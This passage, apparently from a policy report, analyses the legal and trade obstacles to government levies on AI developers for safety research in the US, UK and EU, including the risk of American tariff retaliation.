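Equal shares have a similar weakness. In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's flat taxes on lorries because a lorry that crossed many states would owe each one a full charge, however few miles it drove there. A developer with few customers in a state could object to paying an equal share of a research levy on much the same grounds.

The difference between a tax and a fee can matter for states, unlike Congress, because the federal Internet Tax Freedom Act bars them from imposing taxes that single out electronic commerce but exempts fees for a specific service or benefit. New York's charge for supervision has a good claim to be a fee. A levy that paid universities for research would look more like a tax, and the state would have to show that it treated online AI services no worse than comparable offline ones. Maryland's 2021 tax on digital advertising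 has faced years of litigation, partly over this Act. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Maryland could not stop companies from listing the tax separately on customers' bills, so a state that imposed an AI levy should expect developers to show customers its cost.

### Authority abroad and American retaliation

British ministers also need clear permission from Parliament to impose a charge. In the early 1920s the courts held that the government could not charge a dairy company twopence a gallon for a licence to buy milk, because Parliament had not authorised it. Parliament can give permission in general terms and let ministers set the rates. The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers impose a levy on betting companies, but they did not use the power until 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from customers, and a fifth of the money is for research. An AI levy could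 use almost the same structure.

The European Union has less freedom to impose a levy because tax measures need the unanimous agreement of its members, while most single-market laws need only a qualified majority. A proposed 3% tax on large digital companies failed for that reason after 2018. The fee on large online platforms avoided the unanimity requirement because it only covers the cost of supervising them. A levy for outside research would be harder to present as the cost of supervision, so one unwilling government might be able to block it.

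Foreign governments also have to consider how the United States will react, since many of the largest AI developers are American. France introduced a 3% tax on large digital companies in 2019. The US government concluded that it discriminated against American firms and announced 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, then suspended them before they took effect. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a similar tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. Retaliation is not automatic, however, since Britain kept its 2% digital tax when it reached a trade agreement with the United States that year.

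Retaliatory tariffs could cost far more than a safety levy would raise. If American developers sold $2 billion of AI services a year in Britain, a 0.3% levy would collect $6 million from them, while a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of goods would come to $325 million. The levy's small size might keep it out of a trade dispute, but American officials have objected to the principle of such charges as well as the amounts.

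A government could reduce the risk by charging domestic and foreign developers at the same rate and letting American companies use the research for free. It should also avoid a revenue threshold just high enough to exempt its own firms. The US government would find it hardest to call a foreign levy discriminatory if it already charged developers a similar one at home.
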